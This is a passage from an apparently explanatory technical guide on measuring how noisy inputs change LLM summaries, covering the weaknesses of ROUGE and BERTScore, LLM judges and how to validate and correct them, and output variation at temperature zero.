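With the clean summary as the reference, recall is (0.72 + 0.95 + 0.97) / 3 = 0.88, precision is (0.95 + 0.97) / 2 = 0.96, and F1 is 0.92. The word "not" has no counterpart in the reversed summary, but BERTScore's greedy matching still pairs it with "reduce" and gives it 0.72. ROUGE-1 gives no credit for an unmatched word, so its F1 for the same two fragments is only 0.80.

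The two copies of "reduce" match at 0.95 instead of 1 because their contexts differ. BERTScore could in principle register a lost negation through such shifts in the neighbouring words' vectors, but whether it does depends on how much "not" changes the underlying model's vectors.

Zhang and colleagues also offer an option that gives rare words more weight. It uses the inverse document frequency (idf):

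idf(w) = −log(share of the reference sentences that contain w)

A word that occurs in every sentence has a weight of 0, while one that occurs in one sentence in a hundred has a weight of 4.6. This option therefore gives more weight to most names and many numbers, which are rare, and less to negations, which are common. If "not" has a weight of 1 in the invented example and the other two words have a weight of 3, recall for the reversed finding rises from 0.88 to 0.93. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the weighting clearly helped with image captions but made little consistent difference for translations.

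### Why raw scores bunch near the top

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but the BERTScores of real text pairs fall in a much narrower range. Even unrelated sentences may score above 0.8 with some models. To make the scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues paired up random sentences from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. They made a million pairs for each language and model and used the average score as a baseline, b. The rescaled score is

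rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b)

Rescaling BERTScore against a baseline gives an average pair of unrelated sentences a score of 0 and keeps a perfect match at 1. With an illustrative baseline of 0.83, a raw score of 0.93 becomes (0.93 − 0.83) / (1 − 0.83) ≈ 0.59.

In fmeval's toy example, the false summary "It is summer" scored 0.93, which would be an excellent school mark. Rescaling the scores with the same illustrative baseline widens the gap between that summary and the correct "It is autumn" from 0.05 to 0.29.

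Rescaling never changes which of two texts has the higher score, but it can change which of two models looks more robust when the tester reports percentage changes, as Amazon Bedrock does. Suppose noise lowers one model's raw BERTScore from 0.98 to 0.93 and another's from 0.90 to 0.87. The raw drops are 5.1% and 3.3%, so the second model looks more robust. After rescaling, the drops are 33% and 43%, so the first model looks more robust. A percentage change in BERTScore is hard to interpret unless the tester states whether the scores were raw or rescaled.

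The baseline also comes from single sentences, while summaries often contain several. When the texts are longer, each token has more tokens it can be matched with, so its best match is likely to be closer. Two unrelated page-long summaries would therefore probably score somewhat above 0 even after rescaling.

### Negations, numbers and swapped names

Researchers can test a score by making a known change to a sentence and measuring how far the score falls. Negation is the best-studied change, and *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews several studies of it. In one, Leung and colleagues used BERTScore and a related method to compare 20 pairs of equivalent and negated sentences, and the similarity scores stayed high despite the negation. In another, the scores fell for other kinds of change but stayed relatively high for negated sentences.

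The word "not" has little effect on BERTScore, apparently because it has little effect on what BERT, the underlying model, predicts. The same paper describes a study in which Ettinger hid the last word of simple statements about what category a thing belongs to and had BERT fill it in. BERT supplied the correct category whether or not the statement was negated, so it would complete "A robin is not a" with "bird".

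BERTScore can also miss large numerical errors. *FinNuE* (2025), which tests it on financial text, compares statements that revenue increased by 3.56%, 4% and 40%. The first two agree after rounding, while the third is about ten times too large. BERT-like models may split "3.56" into the tokens "3", "." and "56", none of which represents the size of the whole number. Greedy matching pairs "4" with "40" because their vectors are similar, so the score stays high.

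ROUGE does no better here and can score a tenfold error above a more precise figure. Some ROUGE programs remove punctuation, which turns "3.56%" into two words, "3" and "56". If the reference is "revenue increased by 4%", three of the five words in the 3.56% version match, giving an F1 of 0.67. In the 40% version, three of the four words match, giving an F1 of 0.75.

Swapped names are the one kind of change on which BERTScore has a clear lead over ROUGE-L. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 667 items from PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs made by moving words around. Some pairs are paraphrases, while others, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", share every word but differ in meaning. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen paraphrase pair scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with different meanings. ROUGE-L reached 0.536,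 hardly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. BERTScore reached 0.685, which means it still put the wrong pair first in almost a third of cases. On ordinary question pairs, without the deliberate swaps, the two were almost level, with 0.740 for ROUGE-L and 0.761 for BERTScore.

Scores of this type can also penalize omissions and reversed negations too lightly, according to *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of programs that use brain recordings to identify what speech a person heard.

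These tests show that a false summary can score high, but not how often that happens with real summaries. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* points out that errors researchers introduce on purpose rarely match the ones summarization models make. Typos may lead a model to invent a cause or merge two people into one, and such errors usually change more words than dropping a "not" does.

### Two broader tests

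Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, compared several kinds of similarity measure on a wider range of tasks. They tested ROUGE and three other measures that compare words or characters directly, along with five commercial embedding models. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, and they compared these vectors by cosine similarity. They did not test BERTScore, which also uses vectors.

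In one task, the researchers used people's ratings of summaries and choices between pairs of summaries to check whether the summaries people preferred were also the most similar to the source text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best embedding model scored 0.682 and ROUGE scored 0.568.

In another task, Goel and colleagues inserted irrelevant text into documents or cut passages out. The similarity to the original should fall in proportion to the amount of text added or removed. ROUGE scored 0.875, and the best embedding model scored 0.794. This makes sense because counting words directly measures how much of a text has changed. The result also suggests that ROUGE is useful for finding summaries that contain inserted text.

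The third task was the closest to a noise test. The researchers changed each document in three ways that preserved its meaning, such as adding typos, and in three ways that altered it, such as negation. To pass, a measure had to rank the version with the same meaning as most similar to the original, a summary of the original second, and the version with altered meaning last. ROUGE passed in 17.8% of cases and the embedding models in 1.1% to 31.9%. A simple measure of character edits did best, at 33.3%.

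The pass rates are low partly because the criterion is strict. A long law with a few negated clauses still shares nearly all its words with the original, while a summary of the law shares far fewer. It is debatable whether the altered law should count as less similar than the summary, even though the alteration may matter more to a lawyer. Still, no measure in the test came close to separating harmless changes from harmful ones.

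*LMU at PerAnsSumm 2025* (Agustoslu, 2025) provides evidence from real summaries, written for a medical summarization contest. It compares four ways of summarizing answers to health questions from an online forum. The same language model, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), wrote all the final summaries after extra training on the task. In one version, its instructions included a worked example. In two others, a model first listed the key points of the answers, and the 8-billion-parameter model used this list to write the summary. The last column gives the mean of two automatic scores, AlignScore and SummaC, which estimate how well one text supports the statements in another.

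| Method | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Factual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 0.255 | 0.645 | 0.282 |
| With a worked example | 0.191 | 0.651 | 0.226 |
| With key points listed by the same model | 0.223 | 0.541 | 0.276 |
| With key points listed by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.215 | 0.535 | 0.302 |

The method with the best factual score had the lowest BERTScore, and the method with the worst factual score had the highest. Compared with the trained model alone, the two versions with key points had BERTScores that were lower by nearly the same amount, so BERTScore alone could not distinguish them, although the factual score rose in one and fell slightly in the other.

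The evidence is limited because the contest's test set contained only 50 items, programs rather than people judged the facts, and most of the gain came from one metric. AlignScore rose from 0.324 to 0.356, while SummaC rose only from 0.240 to 0.247. But the results fit with the tests on single sentences: resemblance to a reference can improve while factual accuracy gets worse, or the reverse.

### Length

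A single wrong word matters less to the score in a longer summary, though it may matter just as much to the reader. If a summary has n words and the noisy-input version differs only by one missing word, the ROUGE-1 F1 is

F1 = 2(n − 1) / (2n − 1)

This gives 0.94 for the nine-word summary of the trial, 0.995 for a 100-word summary, and 0.999 for one of 553 words, the average length of the reference summaries in fmeval's built-in data. BERTScore also averages over all the tokens, so a reversed finding lowers it less in a longer summary too. To catch reversed findings in long summaries, a tester should compare them sentence by sentence or check the key claims separately.

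Differences in length also limit the score. If one summary has a words and the other has b words, where b is larger, the ROUGE-1 F1 cannot exceed 2a / (a + b). A noisy-input summary half as long as the clean one can score at most 0.67, even if it repeats the clean summary's most important sentences word for word. Reporting the average length of both sets of summaries lets readers see whether length might explain a drop.

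Recall without precision has the opposite problem. Extra text cannot lower it, so it cannot detect noise that the model copies into its output. Suppose a tester inserts the sentence "Bake the loaf for forty minutes" into the trial report, and the model copies it into an otherwise perfect summary. All nine words of the clean summary are still present, so recall is 1.00, but precision is 9/15, or 0.60, and F1 is 0.75.

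Schwöbel and colleagues describe fmeval's ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall-based and only its ROUGE-L as an F-measure, so a model that becomes wordier on noisy input may appear to improve on the first two. This was less of a concern in Lin's original contests, which set target lengths for the summaries, such as 10 or 100 words.

BERTScore can also miss differences near the end of a long text, because the underlying model has a length limit. BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, accept at most 512 tokens. An English text of 553 words usually has around 700 tokens, so a program that cuts off the excess ignores roughly the last quarter. Two summaries that differ only in that part get a perfect score. Testers can split long summaries into sections and score each one, or choose a model with a higher limit.

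### Settings that change the score

Two programs can give different ROUGE scores for the same texts. *CiteBench* (2022), a test of how well models write about related scientific papers, reports that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose by about 3 points on a scale of 100 after a switch from one ROUGE package to another. The main cause was stemming, which only one of the packages did by default. Stemming strips word endings so that "death" and "deaths" count as the same word.

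For short texts, the effect can be much larger. Without stemming, "The drug did not reduce death in the trials" shares seven of nine words with the clean summary and scores 0.78. With stemming, it scores 1.00. A tester who scores all the summaries with the same program can still compare them fairly, but a 3-point gap between those scores and another report's may come entirely from the software.

Removing stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "in", can hide a reversed meaning from ROUGE, because lists of stop words often include "not" and "did". After their removal, the clean summary and its reversal both become "drug reduce deaths trial", and ROUGE gives them a perfect score. Yet Lin found that removing stop words often brought ROUGE closer to human ratings. For 100-word summaries of several documents in one contest, the correlation between ROUGE-1 and the ratings rose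 from 0.48 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The judges had rated how much of a human-written summary's content each machine summary covered, and common words have little bearing on coverage even when one of them determines whether a statement is true.

Programs also differ in how they apply ROUGE-L to summaries of more than one sentence. Lin's method compares each reference sentence with every summary sentence and collects the words that match in order. Some programs instead treat the whole summary as one long sequence. Suppose a model reverses the order of the reference's two sentences about the town council: "It also raised the parking fee. The council approved the new bridge." Lin's method gives 1.00 because both sentences match completely. The single-sequence method gives 0.50 because the longest series of words that match in order includes only one of the sentences.

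In a toy example, Schwöbel and colleagues mislabel a ROUGE-1 score as ROUGE-2. The score is 0.67, the share of single words that match between "It is fall" and "It is autumn". Each sentence has two pairs of neighbouring words, and only "it is" appears in both, so ROUGE-2 would be 0.50.

BERTScore has even more settings, including the model, the layer that supplies the vectors, idf weighting and rescaling, so its software produces a code that records them and the software version. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022), for example, prints a code showing that its scores came from layer 40 of the DeBERTa-xlarge-mnli model, without idf weighting and with rescaling. Anyone with the same texts can use the code to repeat the calculation.

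Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, tried to reproduce the published results of BERTScore and three later measures. On BERTScore's original translation test, their correlations with human ratings were within about 0.003 of the published ones. They had more difficulty with MoverScore, which matches words in a more complicated way. Two of its seven results came out 0.012 and 0.031 lower than published. MoverScore's creators explained that they had prepared the text differently in those two cases, which neither their paper nor their code mentioned.

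The choice of model mattered more than the matching method. On one set of translations, BERTScore and MoverScore both had an average correlation of 0.718 with human ratings when they used the same version of BERT. MoverScore's correlation rose to 0.737 with a version that had extra training in judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both models that fmeval offers for BERTScore have had this kind of training. That may make them a better choice than plain BERT, but their scores are not comparable with scores from another model.

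### What the scores are good for

Despite these faults, ROUGE and BERTScore are fast enough to use on every output. Lin estimated that even simple human grading of the summaries in one large contest would take more than 3,000 hours. Zhang and colleagues' program scored 192.5 pairs of sentences per second on an older graphics card. At that rate, a test with 1,000 documents and five noisy copies of each would take 26 seconds to score, although full summaries take longer than single sentences. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) uses BERTScore and a count of edits on hundreds of pairs of summaries for much the same reasons, and adds that such scores are more consistent than manual grading. With fixed settings, the same two texts get the same score each time, whereas a human grader may score them differently when tired.

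The scores are also more reliable as averages than for single summaries. In the 2002 contest for 100-word summaries of single documents, each system's average ROUGE score correlated with its average human rating at 0.98 or better for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. Each average covered 295 summaries, so errors on individual ones could cancel out. The correlations were lower a year earlier, at 0.76 to 0.84 with a single reference, when each average covered 149 summaries.

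Later results are less encouraging. Kryściński and colleagues compared ROUGE with human ratings of newer models' summaries. Its correlations with relevance and factual consistency were at most 0.08 by the measure Lin reports, and about 0.3 by one that uses only the order of the scores. Using up to ten references instead of one did not improve the correlations. Many of the systems in Lin's data copied whole sentences from the source, which seldom reverses a finding. Newer models write their own sentences, so they can get the facts wrong in more ways. In *why is rouge so popular*, Reiter (2022) says he knows of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts how useful a summary is in practice.

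ROUGE is still a quick way to find gross failures. The score is 0 if noise makes a model return nothing, and it is usually very low if the model repeats one phrase endlessly or summarizes an inserted advertisement instead of the document. But a low score can also be a false alarm. The faithful paraphrase of the clean trial summary has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.11, slightly lower than the 0.13 of the unrelated sentence "Bake the loaf for forty minutes", which shares only the word "the" with the summary. A person or an LLM judge therefore has to check low-scoring outputs before the tester counts them as failures.

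BERTScore should be better than ROUGE at telling an off-topic text from a paraphrase, but a system that fails completely can still get a fairly high raw score. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* included a control that produced the same text whatever the brain recording contained. The control's word error rate was close to the maximum, but its BERTScore was still fairly high because fluent, generic English resembles other English.

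A tester can find out which scores indicate failure on their own data by comparing each clean summary with the noisy-input summary of a different document. The scores of these mismatched pairs show how much similarity comes from shared language, style and length alone. If a noisy-input summary and its own clean summary score no higher than the mismatched pairs, the model has probably failed to follow the document.

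## Can a language model judge whether two summaries say the same thing?

An LLM judge is a language model that a tester asks to compare two outputs or grade one. In principle, it can accept a paraphrase that shares hardly any words with the clean summary and reject a summary that has lost the word "not". How reliably it does so depends on what the tester asks and how the two texts differ.

The simplest method is to ask the model whether the two summaries are "same" or "different". A graded score also allows for partial agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for example, uses grades of 0, 2 and 4 for no, partial and exact agreement between an answer and a reference. The judge grades each pair twice, with the texts in opposite orders, and a program divides both grades by 4 and averages them. A pair that gets 4 in one order and 2 in the other scores 0.75.

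### LatticeFlow's test

LatticeFlow AI's *Text Robustness* test uses a judge model to measure how much typos and rephrasing change a chatbot's answers. A program makes noisy copies of each question by adding typos, wrong capitals, punctuation errors and stray spaces, and the judge writes paraphrases of the question. The chatbot answers the original question and then every altered version, and the judge compares each later answer with the first.

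Two answers are equivalent if they convey the same core facts, keep all important constraints (such as numbers, units and yes-or-no decisions) and do not contradict each other. Neither may add or leave out information that would materially change the answer. Wording, formatting, tone and minor details may differ. The judge gives 1 to an equivalent answer and 0.5 to one that is on the same topic but differs meaningfully in content or completeness. It gives 0 to an answer that contradicts the standard, contains a different number or decision, or fails to answer the question.

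The final robustness score is the fraction of altered questions whose answers are equivalent to the standard. LatticeFlow AI's description does not specify how a 0.5 counts. If ten answers get six 1s, three 0.5s and one 0, the result is 0.60 if only full matches count and 0.75 if the program averages the scores. In the description, 0.7 is "moderately robust" and 0.5 is "concerning fragility", so this choice could change the conclusion.

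Very different failures can also get a score of 0. In one of LatticeFlow AI's examples, the chatbot responds to a question about the "boyling poit of watter" by asking the user to rephrase it. In another, the chatbot answers a correctly spelt paraphrase with 212 degrees Celsius, which is the Fahrenheit figure. Both answers get 0, but the wrong number could mislead someone, while the request to rephrase only delays the user by a few seconds.

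Like any comparison between two outputs, the test measures whether they agree, not whether they are correct. If the chatbot had also answered 212 to the original question, it would have scored 1.

### Omissions, additions and contradictions

A summary makes many statements, so a judge may find it hard to decide which differences are material. Comparing summaries claim by claim splits that decision into smaller ones. *RAGChecker* (2024) describes a program with two parts. One breaks a text into claims, single statements that can be checked, and the other decides whether a reference text entails each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the text is. Precision and recall then work as they do in ROUGE, with claims in place of words. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) has a model do all this in one prompt by listing the concrete details in two summaries and counting those they share.

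Two-way entailment asks whether each whole text entails the other. If both answers are yes, the texts mean the same.

Suppose the summary of the clean text is "The council approved the new bridge. It also raised the parking fee." The table shows how each method should treat three summaries of noisy text. The second column gives the likely scores under LatticeFlow AI's rules.

| Change in the noisy-input summary | Graded score | Claim precision | Claim recall | Clean entails noisy? | Noisy entails clean? |
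|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the parking fee | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Yes | No |
| Adds that a school will close | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | No | Yes |
| Says the council lowered the fee | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No | No |

Comparing claims and testing entailment both show which summary contains more, while a verdict of "different" doesn't. But two-way entailment is very strict. If a summary with twenty claims loses one minor claim, it fails the test, while claim recall falls only to 0.95.

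Precision and recall don't distinguish a contradicted claim from a replaced one. Both are 0.50 when the model reverses the decision on the parking fee, and both would also be 0.50 if it replaced the fee with the school closure. Telling these errors apart requires a checker that labels contradictions separately. RefChecker does this, but *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) reports that on legal texts RefChecker missed many real contradictions and flagged claims that contradicted nothing. Extracting the claims seems easier. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) compared the claims RAGChecker extracted with a person's and found a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.86. Any claim the extractor misses is left out when the summaries are compared.

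### Entailment and length

Two-way entailment has worked well on short answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used a fairly small natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They put the question before each answer, because "Paris" entails nothing by itself. When they labelled 300 answers by hand, the method was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. They chose question answering partly because the truth is easier to establish there than in summarization.

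Summaries of the same document often differ in length, and this can lead a model to underrate how similar they are. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence that names Paris as the French capital. NLI models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. An embedding model made the opposite error, giving 0.91 to pairs in which one answer was right and the other had the key fact changed. Hoche and colleagues picked these pairs to expose weaknesses that their own model is meant to fix, so the scores don't measure how often such failures occur in practice.

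A tester can use a general language model instead of an NLI model and give it looser instructions. *VISTA* (2026) prompts the model to check entailment in both directions, but to ignore differences in "wording or detail level" and compare only the core claims. This should help when the summaries differ in length, but a summary that leaves out the parking fee may pass as equivalent.

### Judges overlook what is missing

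Even a judge told to look for omissions tends to miss them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built pairs of medical consultation notes that were identical except for one planted error, which was a missing fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. A judge read the transcript of the consultation and scored each note. The researchers then measured how often the note with the error scored lower than the one without it, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50.

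Eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. Rewording the instructions or asking eight times made little difference. Having a model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more, but most omissions still went unnoticed. One program that did this flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes. A single prompt with the same steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%.

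Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models saw an original and an edited document together. The models found insertions well, but their scores were on average 56.9% lower for omissions. Comparing two summaries should still be easier than comparing a note with a long transcript, because a statement missing from one summary is easy to see in the other. To catch omissions, a tester should have the judge list the claims in the clean summary and look for each one in the noisy-input summary, then do the same in reverse.

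### Checking summaries against the source

Comparing two summaries can't reveal an error that both contain, but automatic factuality metrics can, because they check each summary against the source document. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six of these metrics on 711 human-written summaries of science fiction stories, legal judgments and computer science papers. The sources averaged about 6,000 to 15,000 tokens. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways meant to keep it accurate, so a reliable metric should have given every version nearly the same score. The table shows the average scores of four metrics on the legal summaries.

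| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Negations added | Unrelated source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |

AlignScore fell by more than a quarter after paraphrasing. MiniCheck and UniEval changed much less, except when GPT-4o added negations that were meant to be logically equivalent, such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive".

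Those low scores may be partly correct. Mujahid and colleagues checked the rewrites with an NLI model, which labeled 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradicting the original, compared with at most about 5% for any other rewrite. They argue that a negated summary can keep its overall meaning even when its individual sentences look contradictory. But in one of their examples, the original says that certain programs learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the rewrite says that they do not. No person checked the rewrites, so the study cannot separate the metrics' mistakes from GPT-4o's.

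Copying an unrelated sentence from the source raised three of the four scores (last column). So if a tester inserts an advertisement into a document and the model copies it into the summary, a metric that uses the noisy document as its source may rate the summary as more factual. Scoring both summaries against the clean document is safer. These metrics cover only the statements a summary contains, so omissions need a separate check.

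The scores also depend heavily on the type of document. MiniCheck gave the original summaries of legal judgments an average score of 0.84, compared with 0.56 for stories and 0.32 for scientific papers, so a tester should compare scores only between documents of the same type.

### When counting words does as well

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, compared automatic measures with people's judgments of short hotel highlights, which a language model had written from longer descriptions. Around 20 people judged each of 120 highlights. The researchers then correlated each measure with the share of people who saw an error:

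| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Newer NLI model | 0.67 |
| Word overlap with the description | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.41 |
| Older NLI model | 0.08 |

Simple word overlap performed almost as well as the best NLI model and far better than the older one. This is plausible for short texts that stay close to their source, since an invented detail, such as a sea view, adds words that the description lacks. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. For single outputs, ROUGE-L correlated at about 0.3 to 0.5 with the ratings of a person and an LLM judge, while the correlation for a measure of semantic similarity stayed below 0.1.

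Schmidtová and colleagues also had people and language models mark the errors in 496 highlights. Two sets of annotators marked 320 and 315 errors, GPT-4o marked 556, and o3-mini marked very few. The researchers conclude that language models are unreliable for this task, but the human labels were also poor. Only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks, and when experts reviewed a sample, slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. On the shorter descriptions, GPT-4o's marks overlapped with each human set about as much as the two human sets did with each other (F1 of 0.27 and 0.29, compared with 0.28). The models are also old, so the study is better evidence of how hard the task is than of what current models can do.

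### Typos and padding in what the judge reads

A model may copy typos from a noisy document into its summary, and a judge comparing the meaning of two summaries should ignore them. Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a system that grades students' short answers about handling situations at work or in their studies, in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*. Language models extract features from each answer, and a statistical formula turns these into a grade from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 answers in ways that should not affect the grade and had the system grade them again.

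The original average was 3.11. Randomly editing 30% of the characters, which leaves only about one in six five-letter words intact, lowered the average only to 2.98. It fell to 2.24 with 40% edited and 1.70 with 50%. Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer but changed the average by only 0.01. Repeating the whole answer lowered it to 2.82, and adding a stock sentence about being respectful raised it to 3.28. When the researchers paired answers with the wrong questions, the average was 1.69 if the question tested a different skill and 2.38 if it tested the same one.

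These results are encouraging, but they come from one system, which the researchers' employer built and trained on human grades. That system grades single answers, and a judge that compares two summaries might behave differently. Tolerance for typos can also be a drawback, since a judge that ignores a misspelt surname or drug name will not report it.

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, found judges less steady. Their program rewrites answers to test whether a judge changes its verdict when it should and keeps it otherwise. None of the four judges they tested was reliable on every task. On most tasks, the judges did worst after changes to layout alone, such as extra spaces or blank lines. The researchers suggest that typos would also disrupt judges more than rewording, but they didn't test typos, and Walsh and Ivan's results suggest the opposite. Most of the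 tests in *Judge Reliability Harness* had only ten items, so a single item changed the score by ten percentage points.

### Validating a judge

Before trusting a language model as a judge, a tester should try it on pairs with known answers. A verdict of "different" on two identical texts is a mistake. Identical pairs are an easy test, so the tester should add faithful paraphrases, which show how often the judge mistakes a change in wording for a change in meaning. The tester should also swap the order of the texts in every pair. A verdict on whether they mean the same thing should stay the same, but a verdict on whether the first entails the second can change, because entailment may hold in only one direction.

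Summary pairs with deliberate errors show which errors the judge misses. The tester removes a fact from a summary, adds one or changes a number, and measures the detection rate for each kind of error separately, since an average would hide the judge's weakness at detecting omissions. Creating an omission takes care. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove a fact completely from a note, 44% of their attempts failed the checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

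Testing a judge also requires real pairs with human labels, because planted errors may differ from those a model makes. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people checked a judge's verdicts on semantic equivalence for 150 examples. Their agreement with the judge was 0.68 and 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with each other was 0.63, so the judge did as well as a third person might.

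How well a judge's scores match human ratings depends on who provides the ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores with two sets of human ratings of the same 1,600 summaries. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Human raters also disagree with each other. In the three sets of ratings that *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines, raters lacked high consensus on more than a third of the items for every criterion. A report should therefore state who labelled the pairs and how often they agreed.

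### Correcting for the judge's errors

Validation also lets the tester correct the share of pairs that the judge flags as different. Let r be the true share of changed pairs, s the share of real changes that the judge catches, and f the share of unchanged pairs that it wrongly flags. Then

flagged share = s × r + f × (1 − r), and therefore r = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

If a judge flags 12% of pairs, wrongly flags 5% of unchanged pairs and catches 80% of real changes, the estimated true rate is

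r = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.093, or 9.3%

In a test with 1,000 pairs, this means about 93 really changed and the judge flagged 75 of them. It also flagged 45 of the 907 unchanged pairs, for a total of 120. More than a third of the flags are therefore false alarms, and the correction can't show which ones.

The estimate depends on how accurately the tester measures the two error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an equivalent formula with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in those rates. If the tester measured them on 100 unchanged and 100 changed pairs, the 95% interval for this example runs from about 2% to 15%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, because most pairs are unchanged. If the judge actually flags 10% of unchanged pairs instead of 5%, the estimate drops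 from 9.3% to 2.9%. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labelling work, the tester should label nearly four unchanged pairs for every changed one.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the validation pairs and in the real test. This assumption can fail if the planted changes are too obvious. If the judge detects 80% of planted changes but only 50% of real ones, the true rate in the example is 15.6%, not 9.3%.

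Using the same error rates for two different models is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with judges that marked exam answers as right or wrong. On biology questions, the divisor s − f for one judge was 0.09 with one model's answers and 0.38 with the other's. In one comparison, shared error rates made the more accurate model appear clearly less accurate. A tester who compares two summarizers should therefore validate the judge separately on each one's summaries. A small divisor is also a reason for caution, because it magnifies errors. At 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of about 11 points in the estimate.

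## How much do outputs differ when no noise is added?

A similarity score or an LLM judge may correctly show that a model's summary of a noisy text differs from its summary of the clean text. But the noise may not have caused the difference, because a model can write two different summaries of the same clean text.

Outputs for the same input differ mainly because of sampling. Suppose a model has written "The council" and gives "approved" a probability of 60% as the next word and "backed" a probability of 40%. Two runs will then choose different words 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Every later word depends on the ones before it, so the two summaries may go on to report different facts.

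A tester can remove this element of chance by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token. Not every model lets users choose a temperature; OpenAI's GPT-5-mini does not, according to *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026). Outputs can differ even at temperature zero.

### Differences at temperature zero

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

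A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token probabilities at busy and quiet times.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which it added numbers, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed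 test with a smaller model, the fastest version of the changed software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the original.

Rounding changes which token is most probable only when the top two are almost equally probable. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's choices when it processed texts alone and in batches of 32. The most probable token changed in 62 of 32,640 cases, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of cases with the smallest gaps between the top two tokens' scores.

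This small rate adds up over a whole summary. If each token has a 0.19% chance of changing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one change in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.9981²⁰⁰, or about 32%. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of answers to a set of school mathematics problems differed in at least one place between the two conditions.

Hardware has a similar effect. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models at temperature zero with 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, which are more precise, the standard deviation was zero. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) had found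 accuracy differences of up to 15% between runs of older models that were set up to give the same answer every time.

A tester who reruns one document on an idle machine may miss this variation and wrongly conclude that the model always gives the same output. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran each text twice on its own, no tokens changed. Changing the batch size made a difference with texts of 256 tokens, but not with texts of 512.

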